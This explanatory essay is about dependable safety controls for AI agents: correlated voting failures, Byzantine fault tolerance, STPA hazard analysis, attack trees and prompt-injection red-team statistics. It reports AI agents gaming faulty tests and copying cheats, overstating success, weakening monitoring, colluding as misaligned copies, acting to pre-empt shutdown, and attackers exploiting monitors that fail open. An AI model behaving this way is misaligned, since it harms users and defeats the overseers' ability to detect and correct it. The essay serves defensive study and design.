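In N-version programming, a method that long predates language models, several teams write the same program separately and a vote decides between the outputs. Engineers hoped the versions would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the work, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers put each version through 200 acceptance tests and then ran all 27 on a million random cases.

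Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults were mostly misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of the faults occurred in at least two programs, and many shared failures involved versions from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places, and that testing removes random slips more easily than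 common misconceptions.

The experiment covered one small program. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than it would be if failures were independent, but not that it is useless. Supporters of the method disputed their work, and Knight and Leveson later published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures in systems that must almost never fail. To be 95% confident that joint failures occur less than once in a billion runs, a team would need to run about three billion tests without seeing a joint failure.

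N-version programming is attracting interest again because language models make extra versions cheap to produce, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But these versions may not be independent. Programs generated by one language model lack even the variety that came from the 27 programmers' different educations and work histories.

### Inputs chosen to fool every copy

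If an attacker can find one of the 2% of cases that defeat all three checkers and use it in every attack, the vote will fail every time.

Voting can even make an attack more likely to succeed. Repeated runs of one model on the same input are independent only in that each uses its own random draws. They all have the same probability of a miss on that input, which may be close to 0 for one dangerous command and well over half for another. The table shows how three ways of combining runs change that probability.

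| Chance that one run misses this input | Majority of three misses | Majority of nine misses | All three must allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.003% | 0.01% |
| 40% | 35% | 27% | 6% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% | 22% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A majority vote over repeated runs makes the model's more likely verdict on an input even more likely. This helps with inputs that the model usually judges correctly, which probably include most accidents. For an input that fools the model 60% of the time, nine votes are worse than one. Voting also hurts on some accidents, such as an ambiguous request that most runs misread in the same way.

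Requiring all three runs to allow an action lowers the miss rate in every row but the last, but causes more false alarms. This is usually the better rule for actions that could do serious harm. It does not protect against an input that fools the model every time.

Using different models makes an attack harder if the input has to fool each of them. Kim and colleagues' results suggest some overlap between models' weaknesses, but they come from ordinary exam questions, not inputs designed to deceive. All the checkers may also read the same planted text. Withholding tool outputs from some of them, as Anthropic does with its classifier, prevents text planted in those outputs from reaching every checker.

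Copies of a misaligned model pose a different problem, because they might not be trying to reach the right verdict. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misalignment caused by the agents' situation could be correlated across instances, and that safety properties of individual agents often don't carry over to groups. If one copy has a reason to approve a harmful action, an identical copy asked to check that action may have the same reason, even if the two never communicate. Copies that can communicate can also share what they discover, as the agents that METR investigated did in the Hugging Face break-in.

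### Traitors among the replicas

Computer scientists have a precise theory of groups in which some members may behave in any way at all. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagine generals camped around an enemy city who communicate only by messenger. Some may be traitors. A commanding general sends an order to the lieutenants, who need a procedure that satisfies two conditions:

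- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

In the Byzantine generals problem, a traitor can tell different generals different things. A component with a Byzantine fault can behave in any way, not just stop working. Such faults include a broken sensor that sends conflicting readings and a component under an attacker's control, so a proof of protection against them covers both accidents and attacks.

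The number of components needed to tolerate faults depends on who combines their answers. If a trusted voter collects the answers, and all working components give the same one, the working components only have to outnumber the faulty ones. According to lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin, a system then needs *f* + 1 working components to tolerate *f* faulty ones, or 2*f* + 1 in total, so three components can tolerate one fault.

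Without a trusted voter, the components have to agree among themselves, and three components cannot do this reliably if one may be faulty. Suppose the three are a commander and two lieutenants, one of whom may be a traitor. The first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second reports having heard "retreat". The first cannot tell whether the second is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and so has to obey the commander in case the commander is loyal. If the commander is the traitor, the second lieutenant follows the same reasoning and retreats while the first attacks, even though both are loyal.

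A fourth general solves this. Each lieutenant passes on the order to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions received. If one lieutenant lies, the others still have two true copies. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they receive the same three versions and make the same choice. Lamport and colleagues prove that agreement despite *f* traitors requires at least 3*f* + 1 generals. If the generals can sign their messages with signatures that nobody can forge, the loyal ones can agree despite any number of traitors, because a lieutenant can no longer misreport the commander's order.

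| Faulty components | Needed with a trusted voter | Needed to agree without a voter or signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 |

Both formulas assume a limit on the number of faulty components. That limit is reasonable when faults have separate causes, such as a worn-out part in one machine or an intruder who has broken into one server, but not when the components are seven copies of one model. A planted instruction that fools one copy may fool all seven, and a harmful goal acquired in training is present in every copy. A system built to tolerate three faults then has seven. Adding copies raises the number of faults the system can tolerate, but the new copies can share the same fault.

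Signatures do not solve this problem, since they prove who sent a message but not that the message is right. If all the models share the same false belief, they can agree and still delete the wrong branch.

The theory also assumes that working components give matching answers. Honest language models often disagree, so a dissenting vote is poor evidence of a fault. A designer can still use the theory to look for common causes of failure, by listing what all the checkers share (a model, a prompt, a source of data, an administrator's password) and asking what would happen if each one failed.

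### Cheating that spreads by contact

Agents whose failures are nearly independent at first can lose that independence by seeing one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Vaid forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to report a task they could not complete. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna model.

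When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier code and see whether the automatic tests had accepted it. Among agents who saw only honest work, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat. If three agents' decisions were otherwise independent, a majority would cheat about 0.5% of the time after seeing only honest work and about 99% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat.

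Catching cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. The next agents saw the cheats in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected", and 59 of 172 cheated anyway. In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat. Vaid offers two compatible explanations. Agents seem to treat an acceptance label as permission, because the same code spread much less without it. The code also shows them a method that works, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats too.

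Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, placed one persistently cheating agent in each, and let every agent see the unlabeled work of six neighbors. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

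It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the rates don't measure how often this happens in ordinary work. Something similar has happened without a planted cheat. tbreak reports on a Google DeepMind case study in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a hole in the program that checked proofs, and fake solutions spread through a shared library to all the remaining problems within 27 minutes.

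Most of Vaid's experiments began with a planted record of an accepted example. No outside attacker directed the agents, but an outsider who could place one such example in a shared record might have much the same effect. A team that keeps a shared record should protect it as carefully as it protects the agents' instructions.

Separating the agents completely would stop the copying but would also cut off warnings. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. Timing mattered in the smaller teams, where 20% of agents copied a cheat without a label after a warning, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests and warning the team before then.

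Checkers need to communicate less than workers do, so a designer can hide each checker's verdict from the others until all have voted. This prevents a mistaken or hijacked checker from influencing the others' votes.

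## Analyzing both causes together

A second model or a human reviewer can make one part of a system more dependable, but losses also occur when every part does what its designers intended. For example, an agent may correctly turn a request that nobody thought through into a command, which a deployment tool then carries out as designed. Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment on 27 programs with John Knight, later built a theory of safety around such cases. She also argues that engineers should treat safety and security as one problem.

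### Starting from losses

Leveson defines safety as freedom from losses and lets the system's stakeholders decide which losses matter. The definition covers losses from any cause, including theft and sabotage as well as mistakes. She starts with losses largely for practical reasons. Designers can only guess who might attack and how, but they know their own system and can change it. They can also write down a few unacceptable losses, whereas a list of threats could go on indefinitely.

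One of her examples is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program by making them spin too fast. The control software sped them up because it had wrong data about how fast they were already turning. A broken sensor could have produced the same wrong data, and a mechanical speed limiter would have protected the centrifuges in either case.

The limiter is a favorable example, though, because malware can't rewrite a mechanical part. A limit written into the same control software might have coped with a broken sensor, but the attackers could have removed it. Designers want to keep centrifuges from spinning too fast whether the cause is an accident or an attack, but the cause affects which safeguards will work.

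Leveson's method for finding such states is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which has four steps:

1. Analysts list the losses and the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Each hazard, turned around, gives a constraint that the system has to satisfy.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent, and it acts on its beliefs about whatever it controls.
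3. For each command, they ask whether it would be hazardous to leave it out, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. They look for scenarios that could lead to each hazardous command, or that could stop a correct command from working.

In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) extended the method to cover attacks and called the result STPA-Sec. The first three steps are almost unchanged. In the fourth, analysts also ask how someone could deliberately cause each scenario, for instance by falsifying or blocking the feedback a controller relies on.

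Google has tried using the original method to analyze the reliability of its services. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and that catching them beforehand would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for the effort, but it is Google's own estimate and concerns reliability, so it is weak evidence of how well the security extension works.

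### A coding agent that releases software

Suppose a company lets a coding agent release new versions of its software to production. The company wants to avoid destroying or exposing customer data, or leaving customers without service for hours. The table shows one example of each type of hazardous action from the third step.

| Hazardous action | Loss | Accidental scenario | Adversarial scenario | Constraint |
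|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases a version that erases customer records | Data destroyed | The agent tested it on an empty database, where nothing could go wrong | An outsider plants an instruction in a bug report | The release service refuses changes to customer records until a backup beyond the agent's reach has passed a restore test |
| Releases before the security review ends | Data exposed | The agent reads "review started" as "review passed" | A misaligned agent changes the code after the review | The release service accepts only the exact version that the reviewer approved |
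| Fails to withdraw a faulty release | Service down | Error reports arrive late, so the release looks healthy | An intruder suppresses the error reports | The release service withdraws a version if errors rise or reports stop, using measurements from a separately protected system |
| Stops halfway through moving records to a new database | Data destroyed | The session reaches its time limit | An outsider triggers a stop at the worst moment | Every move either finishes or restores the earlier state, whoever stops it |

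The last row supports Leveson's view, because one constraint handles both scenarios and neither makes it more expensive. The other rows support it less well. Faster error reports would be enough if delays were only accidental, but an intruder might suppress the reports, so the company also has to protect their source and treat silence as a warning. A clearer status message would prevent the misread review but wouldn't stop an agent from changing the code afterward. A team that considered only accidents would have found the right hazards but chosen weaker constraints.

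### STPA applied to frontier AI

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) provide the fullest application to agents in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They analyzed a coding agent inside a generic frontier AI company reconstructed from public documents. Their control structure has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent itself. Starting from six losses and eight hazards, they examined seven commands, such as stopping the agent or changing its permissions. A language model then generated about 250 scenarios, and a second instance grouped them into 35 general types.

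In many of these scenarios, no component is broken. In one, the safety team sees that it should stop an agent, but the company's approval procedure takes so long that the order arrives after the harm is done. Testing the agent alone would not reveal this problem. One resulting constraint is that the system must slow an agent down or hold back its output if the agent acts faster than its overseers can detect and respond.

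Very few of the 35 types clearly require a deliberate adversary. One that does involves an agent that notices a coming shutdown and acts before it completes. The small number may reflect the analysts' choices or the language model's tendencies more than the real balance of risks, and Carlucci and colleagues warn that using a model can skew which scenarios are considered. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) therefore applies STPA to AI tools that perform hazard analysis. One hazard it found is that a tampered system description could steer the analysis. A team that looked only at the system under study would probably miss this risk.

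*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) goes further and turns the constraints into rules that software can enforce. In its example, an agent resolves calendar conflicts. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. Without any attack, the agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague an explanation that mentions the appointment.

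The analysis starts from what the affected people value, including the user's privacy and the colleagues' wish to hear about changes promptly, and ends with two rules. An email must not contain data that is private to someone other than its recipient, and every change to an event must lead directly to one email to each attendee. Doshi and colleagues checked a formal model of the agent with Alloy, a program that searches every possible run up to a set length. Alloy quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still let the agent reschedule meetings.

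The privacy rule would also stop a hijacked agent from leaking the appointment, as long as the appointment has the right privacy label and the attacker can't change that label. Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with one narrow job because they think precise requirements are hard to state for a general-purpose one. That is a serious limitation for coding agents, whose users may ask for almost anything. They also had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a working agent.

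### Putting failures and attacks in one tree

STPA produces scenarios and constraints but no probabilities, so it can't show which scenario to work on first. Fault trees can, at least for accidents. Engineers have used them since the early 1960s to work out how small failures combine into a large one. The event to avoid is at the top. Below it, an AND gate means all the events under it must happen, and an OR gate means one is enough. Attack trees, which followed in the 1990s, have the same form but represent an attacker's steps.

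Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, compared 14 ways of modeling safety and security together, half of which combine these two kinds of tree. The trees look alike but treat an OR gate differently. For two independent events with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂,

fault tree: *p*₁ + *p*₂ − *p*₁*p*₂

attack tree: max(*p*₁, *p*₂).

Either failure or both can happen by chance, so analysts include all three cases in the fault tree. For the attack tree, they assume that an attacker picks the more promising route.

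Suppose a company permanently loses its production data only if something deletes the live copy and no backup works (all the numbers here are invented). In a given year, there is a 4% chance that an agent deletes the live copy by mistake and a 3% chance that a faulty script does. The OR gate combines these into a 6.88% chance of accidental deletion. The backup fails by chance 5% of the time, so the AND gate gives a 0.34% chance of accidental loss (6.88% × 5%).

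Now suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone seriously tries to destroy the data. They can plant an instruction for the agent, which works 40% of the time, or use a stolen password, which works 30% of the time. They choose the first because it works more often. Once in, they can ruin the backups 80% of the time, because the agent's password also opens those. The yearly chance of losing both the data and the backups to an attack is therefore 1% × 40% × 80%, or 0.32%. The table shows what two improvements would do.

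| | Lost by accident | Lost to an attack | Lost either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.66% |
| Backups under a separate password | 0.34% | 0.02% | 0.36% |
| Regular restore tests, which cut chance backup failures to 1% | 0.07% | 0.32% | 0.39% |
| Both | 0.07% | 0.004% | 0.07% |

The totals in the last column are almost the same for the two improvements, but each improvement reduces only one of the two dangers. A team that combined both causes into a single number would miss this.

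The attack column is also much less reliable than the accident column. The probability that no backup works is 5% after an accident and 80% after an attack, because an attacker who deletes the data will go after the backups too. Using 5% for both would understate the danger of an attack by a factor of 16. Taking the maximum is correct only if the attacker makes one attempt, and an attacker who can try both routes independently gets in 58% of the time instead of 40%. The 1% probability of an attack is the least reliable figure, since it depends partly on the defense, as Cox argued about terrorism. If it were 10%, attacks would be more than nine times as likely as accidents to destroy the data.

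### Four ways the measures can interact

Safety and security measures can also affect each other. Kolb and colleagues classify these interactions using four categories from an earlier survey. The examples here apply those categories to agents.

| Interaction | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependency | One kind of protection needs the other | Undo works against mistakes only while attackers can't alter the saved copies |
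| Mutual reinforcement | The same measure helps with both | A password that opens only the staging environment limits both a confused agent and a hijacked one |
| Antagonism | A measure for one makes the other worse | Locking an account after several wrong passwords keeps out intruders, but also an engineer who is rushing to stop an agent |
| Independence | Neither affects the other | Encrypting backups against theft doesn't change how often an agent misreads a request |

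Kolb and colleagues found that none of the 14 approaches had introduced a new way to represent these interactions, and that nobody had tried the combined methods on a large case. They also give sharper definitions, calling two undesirable events antagonistic with respect to a condition if the condition always brings about one of them, whether it is present or absent. In their running example, a locked house door may trap people in a fire, and an unlocked one can let a burglar in.

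### The cockpit door on Germanwings Flight 9525

On March 24, 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner waited until the captain had left the cockpit, then locked the door and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps. All 150 people on board died. France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, found that the door's design had made it impossible for anyone to get in before the crash.

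Regulators had required stronger doors after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. An American team that studied the design at the time judged the added safety risks small compared with the danger of intruders. The designers planned for one such risk, that the pilots might lose consciousness. A crew member outside could type an emergency code, which sounded a buzzer in the cockpit for 15 seconds. If nobody inside responded, the door unlocked for five seconds. But anyone in the cockpit could cancel the request by moving a switch to "lock", which also disabled the keypad for five minutes, and could do so repeatedly.

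The override presumably existed because a hijacker might force the code out of a flight attendant. It relied on the assumption that any response from inside meant a trustworthy pilot was in control. The system could detect that a pilot was unconscious, but it had no way to distinguish a pilot keeping out a hijacker from one keeping out the captain.

Having two pilots did not help either. Aviation doctors accept about a 1% risk that a pilot becomes incapacitated, because the other can take over. BEA pointed out that this reasoning fails if the second pilot is outside the cockpit or the first is deliberately endangering the aircraft. It concluded that the acceptable risk of missing a mental disorder that could lead to such an act should be at least 100 times lower, or 0.01% at most.

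Even so, BEA recommended no change to the door. FlightGlobal reported that BEA considered an attack from outside a greater threat than sabotage by a pilot. According to Euronews (2016), BEA also argued that no system could prevent threats from both sides. Its recommendations dealt mainly with pilots' health, including better follow-up of those with a history of mental illness and less financial hardship for those who lose their license. The European Aviation Safety Agency had recommended that airlines keep two people in the cockpit at all times, though FlightGlobal noted that it also wanted the benefits reviewed after a year.

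BEA's ranking of the two threats may well be right, but there is little evidence for it. BEA searched records since 1980 and found 12 earlier events in which a crew member acted deliberately, may have done so, or had a mental disorder that affected safety. The list excludes terrorism, so it doesn't allow a direct comparison, and nobody can count the hijackings that the doors have prevented. BEA also reported in its summary of the investigation that information on similar events was limited and hard to obtain.

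### Three similar conflicts for agents

Stopping an agent mid-task can cause the damage that the stop was meant to prevent. Carlucci and colleagues describe an operation that deletes something and then replaces it. Stopping between the two steps leaves the system corrupted. A stopped agent may also leave files locked that other programs need. These are good reasons to let a confused agent finish its current operation, but a hijacked agent could use the extra time to do more harm. One solution is to stop the agent immediately and have a separate service complete or reverse the operation, as in the last row of the table about the coding agent. Developers have to build each operation in advance so that the service can reverse it.

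A similar choice arises when the monitor that checks an agent's actions breaks down. The system can fail open, letting the agent continue unchecked, or fail closed, making the agent wait. The cockpit door failed open because it unlocked if its power failed. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and is down 1% of the time. If the system fails open and breakdowns are random, it lets through 99% × 10% + 1%, or 10.9%, of accidents, only slightly more than the 10% it would let through without breakdowns. But an attacker who can cause a breakdown, or wait for one, gets through every time.

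Failing closed removes that opportunity, but it lets anyone who can crash the monitor halt all the agents, including one in the middle of restoring a service. Failing closed can also cause many more false alarms, as happened when Claude Code's check treated a stronger model's refusals to answer as blocks. A mixed rule avoids much of the conflict by letting agents read files and make reversible changes while the monitor is down, but not delete data or send anything outside.

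Designers also have to decide whether to publish a control's rules. Yang and colleagues found that an honest agent behaves better when it knows the rules. But an attacker can use detailed rules to work out what the control doesn't cover. It helps to separate what the rules forbid from how the control detects violations. A company loses little by telling everyone that agents may not delete customer records, but it has reason to keep its alarm thresholds and list of exceptions private.

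Secrecy has a drawback too, because outsiders can't judge a control they know nothing about. Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies publish summary figures and show the full operating data to an auditor bound to confidentiality. They would like the full data to include how long it takes to respond to an alert and how many exceptions to the rules have accumulated.

### Frequent errors or rare attacks

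When accidents and attacks compete for the same budget, expected cost is an obvious way to compare them. Suppose that a company's agents cause ten accidents a year costing $20,000 each, and that there is a 0.2% chance each year of an attack costing $100 million. Then

10 × $20,000 = $200,000 and 0.2% × $100,000,000 = $200,000.

The two dangers cost the same on average, but they need different controls. A quick way to undo mistakes might cut the cost of each accident to $2,000. Dividing customer data so that no single password gives access to more than a tenth of it might cut the cost of an attack to $10 million.

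| | Accidents, per year | Attacks, per year |
|---|---|---|
| No new control | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Quick undo | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Divided data | $200,000 | $20,000 |

Each control saves an average of $180,000 a year, but the company will probably see only the saving from the accident control. It can check within months whether accidents cost less. It can't check the saving from dividing the data in the same way, because it has a 98% chance of going ten years without an attack whether or not it divides the data.

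The accident estimate is also more reliable than the attack estimate. After a year with ten accidents, the 95% confidence interval for the true yearly average is about five to 18, so the expected yearly cost is between roughly $96,000 and $368,000. Researchers would need about 1,500 years of attack-free records, pooled from many similar companies, to show with the same confidence that the chance of an attack is below 0.2% a year, and attackers would probably change their methods before those records were complete.

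Equal expected costs may also affect the company unequally. If it is worth only $30 million, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss from attacks is $60,000 a year. The other $140,000 falls on its customers and anyone else who is harmed. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore spend too little on preventing the worst attacks.

People who would put most of the effort into ordinary errors can point out that these errors are already happening, that teams can measure them, and that fixes show results. The forecast by Hägele and colleagues that failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents also supports this view. Carlucci and colleagues add some support with a second method, which examines how ordinary variations in people's work can add up. They used it to identify four ways controls could gradually weaken without anyone meaning harm. For example,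 a company might install a new model while its monitors are still calibrated to the old one. But the method assumes that everyone is doing their best, so they could not have found a deliberate failure with it.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made a different version of the case in January 2025. He expects developers to rely on early advanced AI to work out how to make much more capable systems safe. He thinks the most likely disaster is that this AI produces research that looks right but contains errors nobody notices, and he considers deliberate deception by the AI a smaller part of the danger. This argument doesn't fit the figures above, in which errors are frequent and cause small losses, because Wentworth thinks an error could cause the worst loss of all.

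One reply is that a model trying to mislead its developers could produce the same kind of flawed research, and would choose the flaws reviewers are least likely to notice. Better ways to check research would then help against both deliberate and accidental flaws. People who agree with Wentworth can fairly answer that much of the work on deception is designed to detect signs of bad intent, which an honest error doesn't have.

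The case for concentrating on deliberate failures is that an adversary can disable several protections one after another, whereas an accident usually does serious damage only if several happen to fail together. In the example tree, the backup failed 5% of the time after an accident and 80% of the time after an attack. BEA demands a standard 100 times stricter for similar reasons. As Shah and colleagues argued, defenses that withstand an adversary should also withstand mistakes.

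Critics of this position can reply that accidents can also be very large, especially if thousands of copies of an agent make the same error. They can also object that multiplying an enormous loss by a guessed probability makes almost any budget look justified. That is a real weakness, but leaving the attack out of the calculation amounts to guessing that its probability is zero. The cockpit door example is a better objection to the claim that strong security also ensures safety.

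Published evidence can't settle the dispute. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards because nobody outside the companies has data on how often failures happen and how much harm they cause. Whichever side is right, a company can begin with measures that help against both causes, such as narrow access and backups that agents can't delete.

A team should be careful about letting its own incident records set its priorities. Carlucci and colleagues expect controls to weaken in four ways, one of which is that teams remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Removing such a rule makes sense if it covers common errors. But a rule against a rare attack may catch nothing for ten years and still be worth keeping, so the team needs some other way to find out whether it works.

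## Testing a control against errors and against attacks

A team can test a control by staging accidents and rare attacks instead of waiting for real ones. In both cases, testers run the control on harmful actions and count how many get through, but what the count means depends on how the testers chose the actions.

### Sampling and searching

A tester can sample cases from ordinary use and measure the share that the control misses. If the sample is random, that share is an estimate of the real miss rate, with a margin of error that shrinks as the sample grows. The post *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* searched 8,600 real transcripts for two kinds of misbehavior, overstated success and weakened monitoring. One advantage it mentions is that a model in ordinary use isn't being tested, so it can't behave better because it has noticed a test.

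Serious failures are rare in ordinary use, so testers often create the conditions that lead to them. Jha and colleagues, for example, simulated missing files and compared the results with error-free runs. Pan and colleagues treat this as a form of accelerated testing, which engineers have long used on hardware. A tester can run more tasks, feed in corrupted or hostile inputs, or degrade the environment, for instance by making tools fail. When testers introduce a fault, the failure rate they measure applies to runs with that fault, not to all runs.

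Searching for attacks that get past a control can show that particular weaknesses exist, which gives a lower bound on how weak the control is. It doesn't measure the miss rate, because testers try whatever seems likely to get through, drop what fails and develop what works. Ten successes in 1,000 attempts don't mean that the control misses 1% of attacks. The other 990 attempts may have been variations on one bad idea, and the next attacker could start from the ten that worked. If the search finds nothing, that shows only that testers with that much skill, time and access found nothing.

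### No successes in 720 attempts

In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested three Claude models in auto mode on 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as data theft or financial fraud. According to Anthropic, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the models.

A result of zero still leaves room for a real weakness. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

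*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

For 720 attempts the bound is about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario may all have the same outcome, in which case the test contains only 72 separate results and the bound is about 4%. For cases in between, statisticians estimate the effective number of separate results by dividing 720 by 1 + 9ρ, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario.

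| Correlation between repeats | Equivalent independent runs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

Nobody can estimate the correlation from a test with no successes, but another test suggests that it is well above zero. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports on an automated attacker that made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. About 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded, all in 13 of the scenarios. If the successes had fallen at random, they would have been spread across about 27 scenarios.

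Even the 4% applies only to scenarios like the 72 in the set. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those tested, so they were not adapted to the newer models or to auto mode. Neither bound applies to an attacker who studies the current system. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes an attack from outside the set that a security researcher used successfully against Opus 5 in auto mode in August 2026. This is consistent with the earlier zero, because an attacker searching for weaknesses can find one that a fixed set of scenarios doesn't contain.

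The Trajectory Labs result also provides little evidence about auto mode itself, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. With every permission check switched off, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it comes to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had perhaps two attacks to stop.

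To measure a control, testers need attacks that get past the model. In a browser test of the older Claude Opus 4.8, reported in the Opus 5 system card, about 406 of 1,290 attempts (31.5%) succeeded without safeguards. With auto mode, which also scans incoming content, one succeeded. This is much better evidence that the control works, although the attacks again came from a fixed collection.

### One attempt or two hundred

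The number of attempts makes a large difference to how safe a system looks. These are the results of the 40-scenario coding test for Opus 5, when the model could reason before acting:

| | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (33%) |
| With a scan of incoming content | 0.18% | 4 of 40 (10%) |

The rate on the left applies to an attacker with one try at a randomly chosen scenario, and the rate on the right applies to an attacker with 200 tries. Reporting only "0.56%" would make the model look safe against both. The right-hand rate can't be interpreted without the number of attempts, since it can only rise as the attacker continues. On a separate benchmark, an attacker's chance of success against Opus 5 was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with fifteen.

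Anthropic describes the coding test as deliberately generous to the attacker, who can practice on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know the exact setup, and each attempt increases the chance that someone notices. But the automated attacker had trained against earlier models and didn't adapt to Opus 5, which made the test easier for the model. It isn't obvious which matters more, so the 33% figure could be too high or too low for a determined attacker in real use.

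### Apollo's two-week pilot

A search is more useful when the team fixes what it finds and then tests the fix on new attacks. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind. Apollo, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted failures of different severity into real coding sessions to see which ones auto mode would let through.

Anthropic received a set of successful attacks and recommendations, and strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then tested it again on a separate set that Anthropic never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

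Suppose the held-out set contained 1,000 attacks and the old version missed 120 of them, or 12%. The new version would still miss about 60 of those 120, and it would also miss about 18 of the 880 attacks that the old version caught, for a total of about 78, or 7.8%. A team that compared only the totals would see the improvement but not the 18 new misses. The overall 7% includes attacks that Anthropic used to make the fixes, so the held-out result is better evidence that the improvement carries over to new attacks.

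Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic. Apollo designed the attacks to find where the classifier fails, and they were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The mix of actions in the test set reflects what the testers chose to build, not what agents do in use. If the testers had added 1,000 crude attacks, the miss rate would have dropped without any change to auto mode. The 7% is also not the success rate of an attacker who adapts, since that attacker would study the strengthened version and concentrate on what still gets through.

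One of Apollo's lessons for scoring a control concerns when it should step in. It can block a dangerous change when the agent writes it or wait until the agent runs or publishes it, and a test that expects the early block will count the late one as a miss. If a control is meant to prevent harm, testers should count a flag after the damage as a miss. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), monitors looked for harmful tasks split into innocent-looking steps. Those instructed to judge the agent's actions raised their first flag during the harmful part in only 33% to 50% of the harmful runs.

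### Planted failures and natural ones

Most of these tests use planted failures, so testers can create as many cases as they want and know which ones are harmful. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), for example, inserted leaked passwords, unwanted deletions and three other kinds of failure into coding sessions. A control that catches planted failures may not catch those that arise on their own.

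Software engineers have argued for decades about whether artificial faults can stand in for real ones. In mutation testing, a program makes small changes to correct code, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and engineers see how many of these "mutants" their tests catch. According to *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018), early studies found that carefully selected mutants were a good guide to how well tests would detect real faults. But a later study of test ordering concluded that mutants may not be an effective substitute for real faults. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) accepts mutants as valid in many settings, but notes that they may include too many simple slips in arithmetic or logic and too few faulty algorithms.

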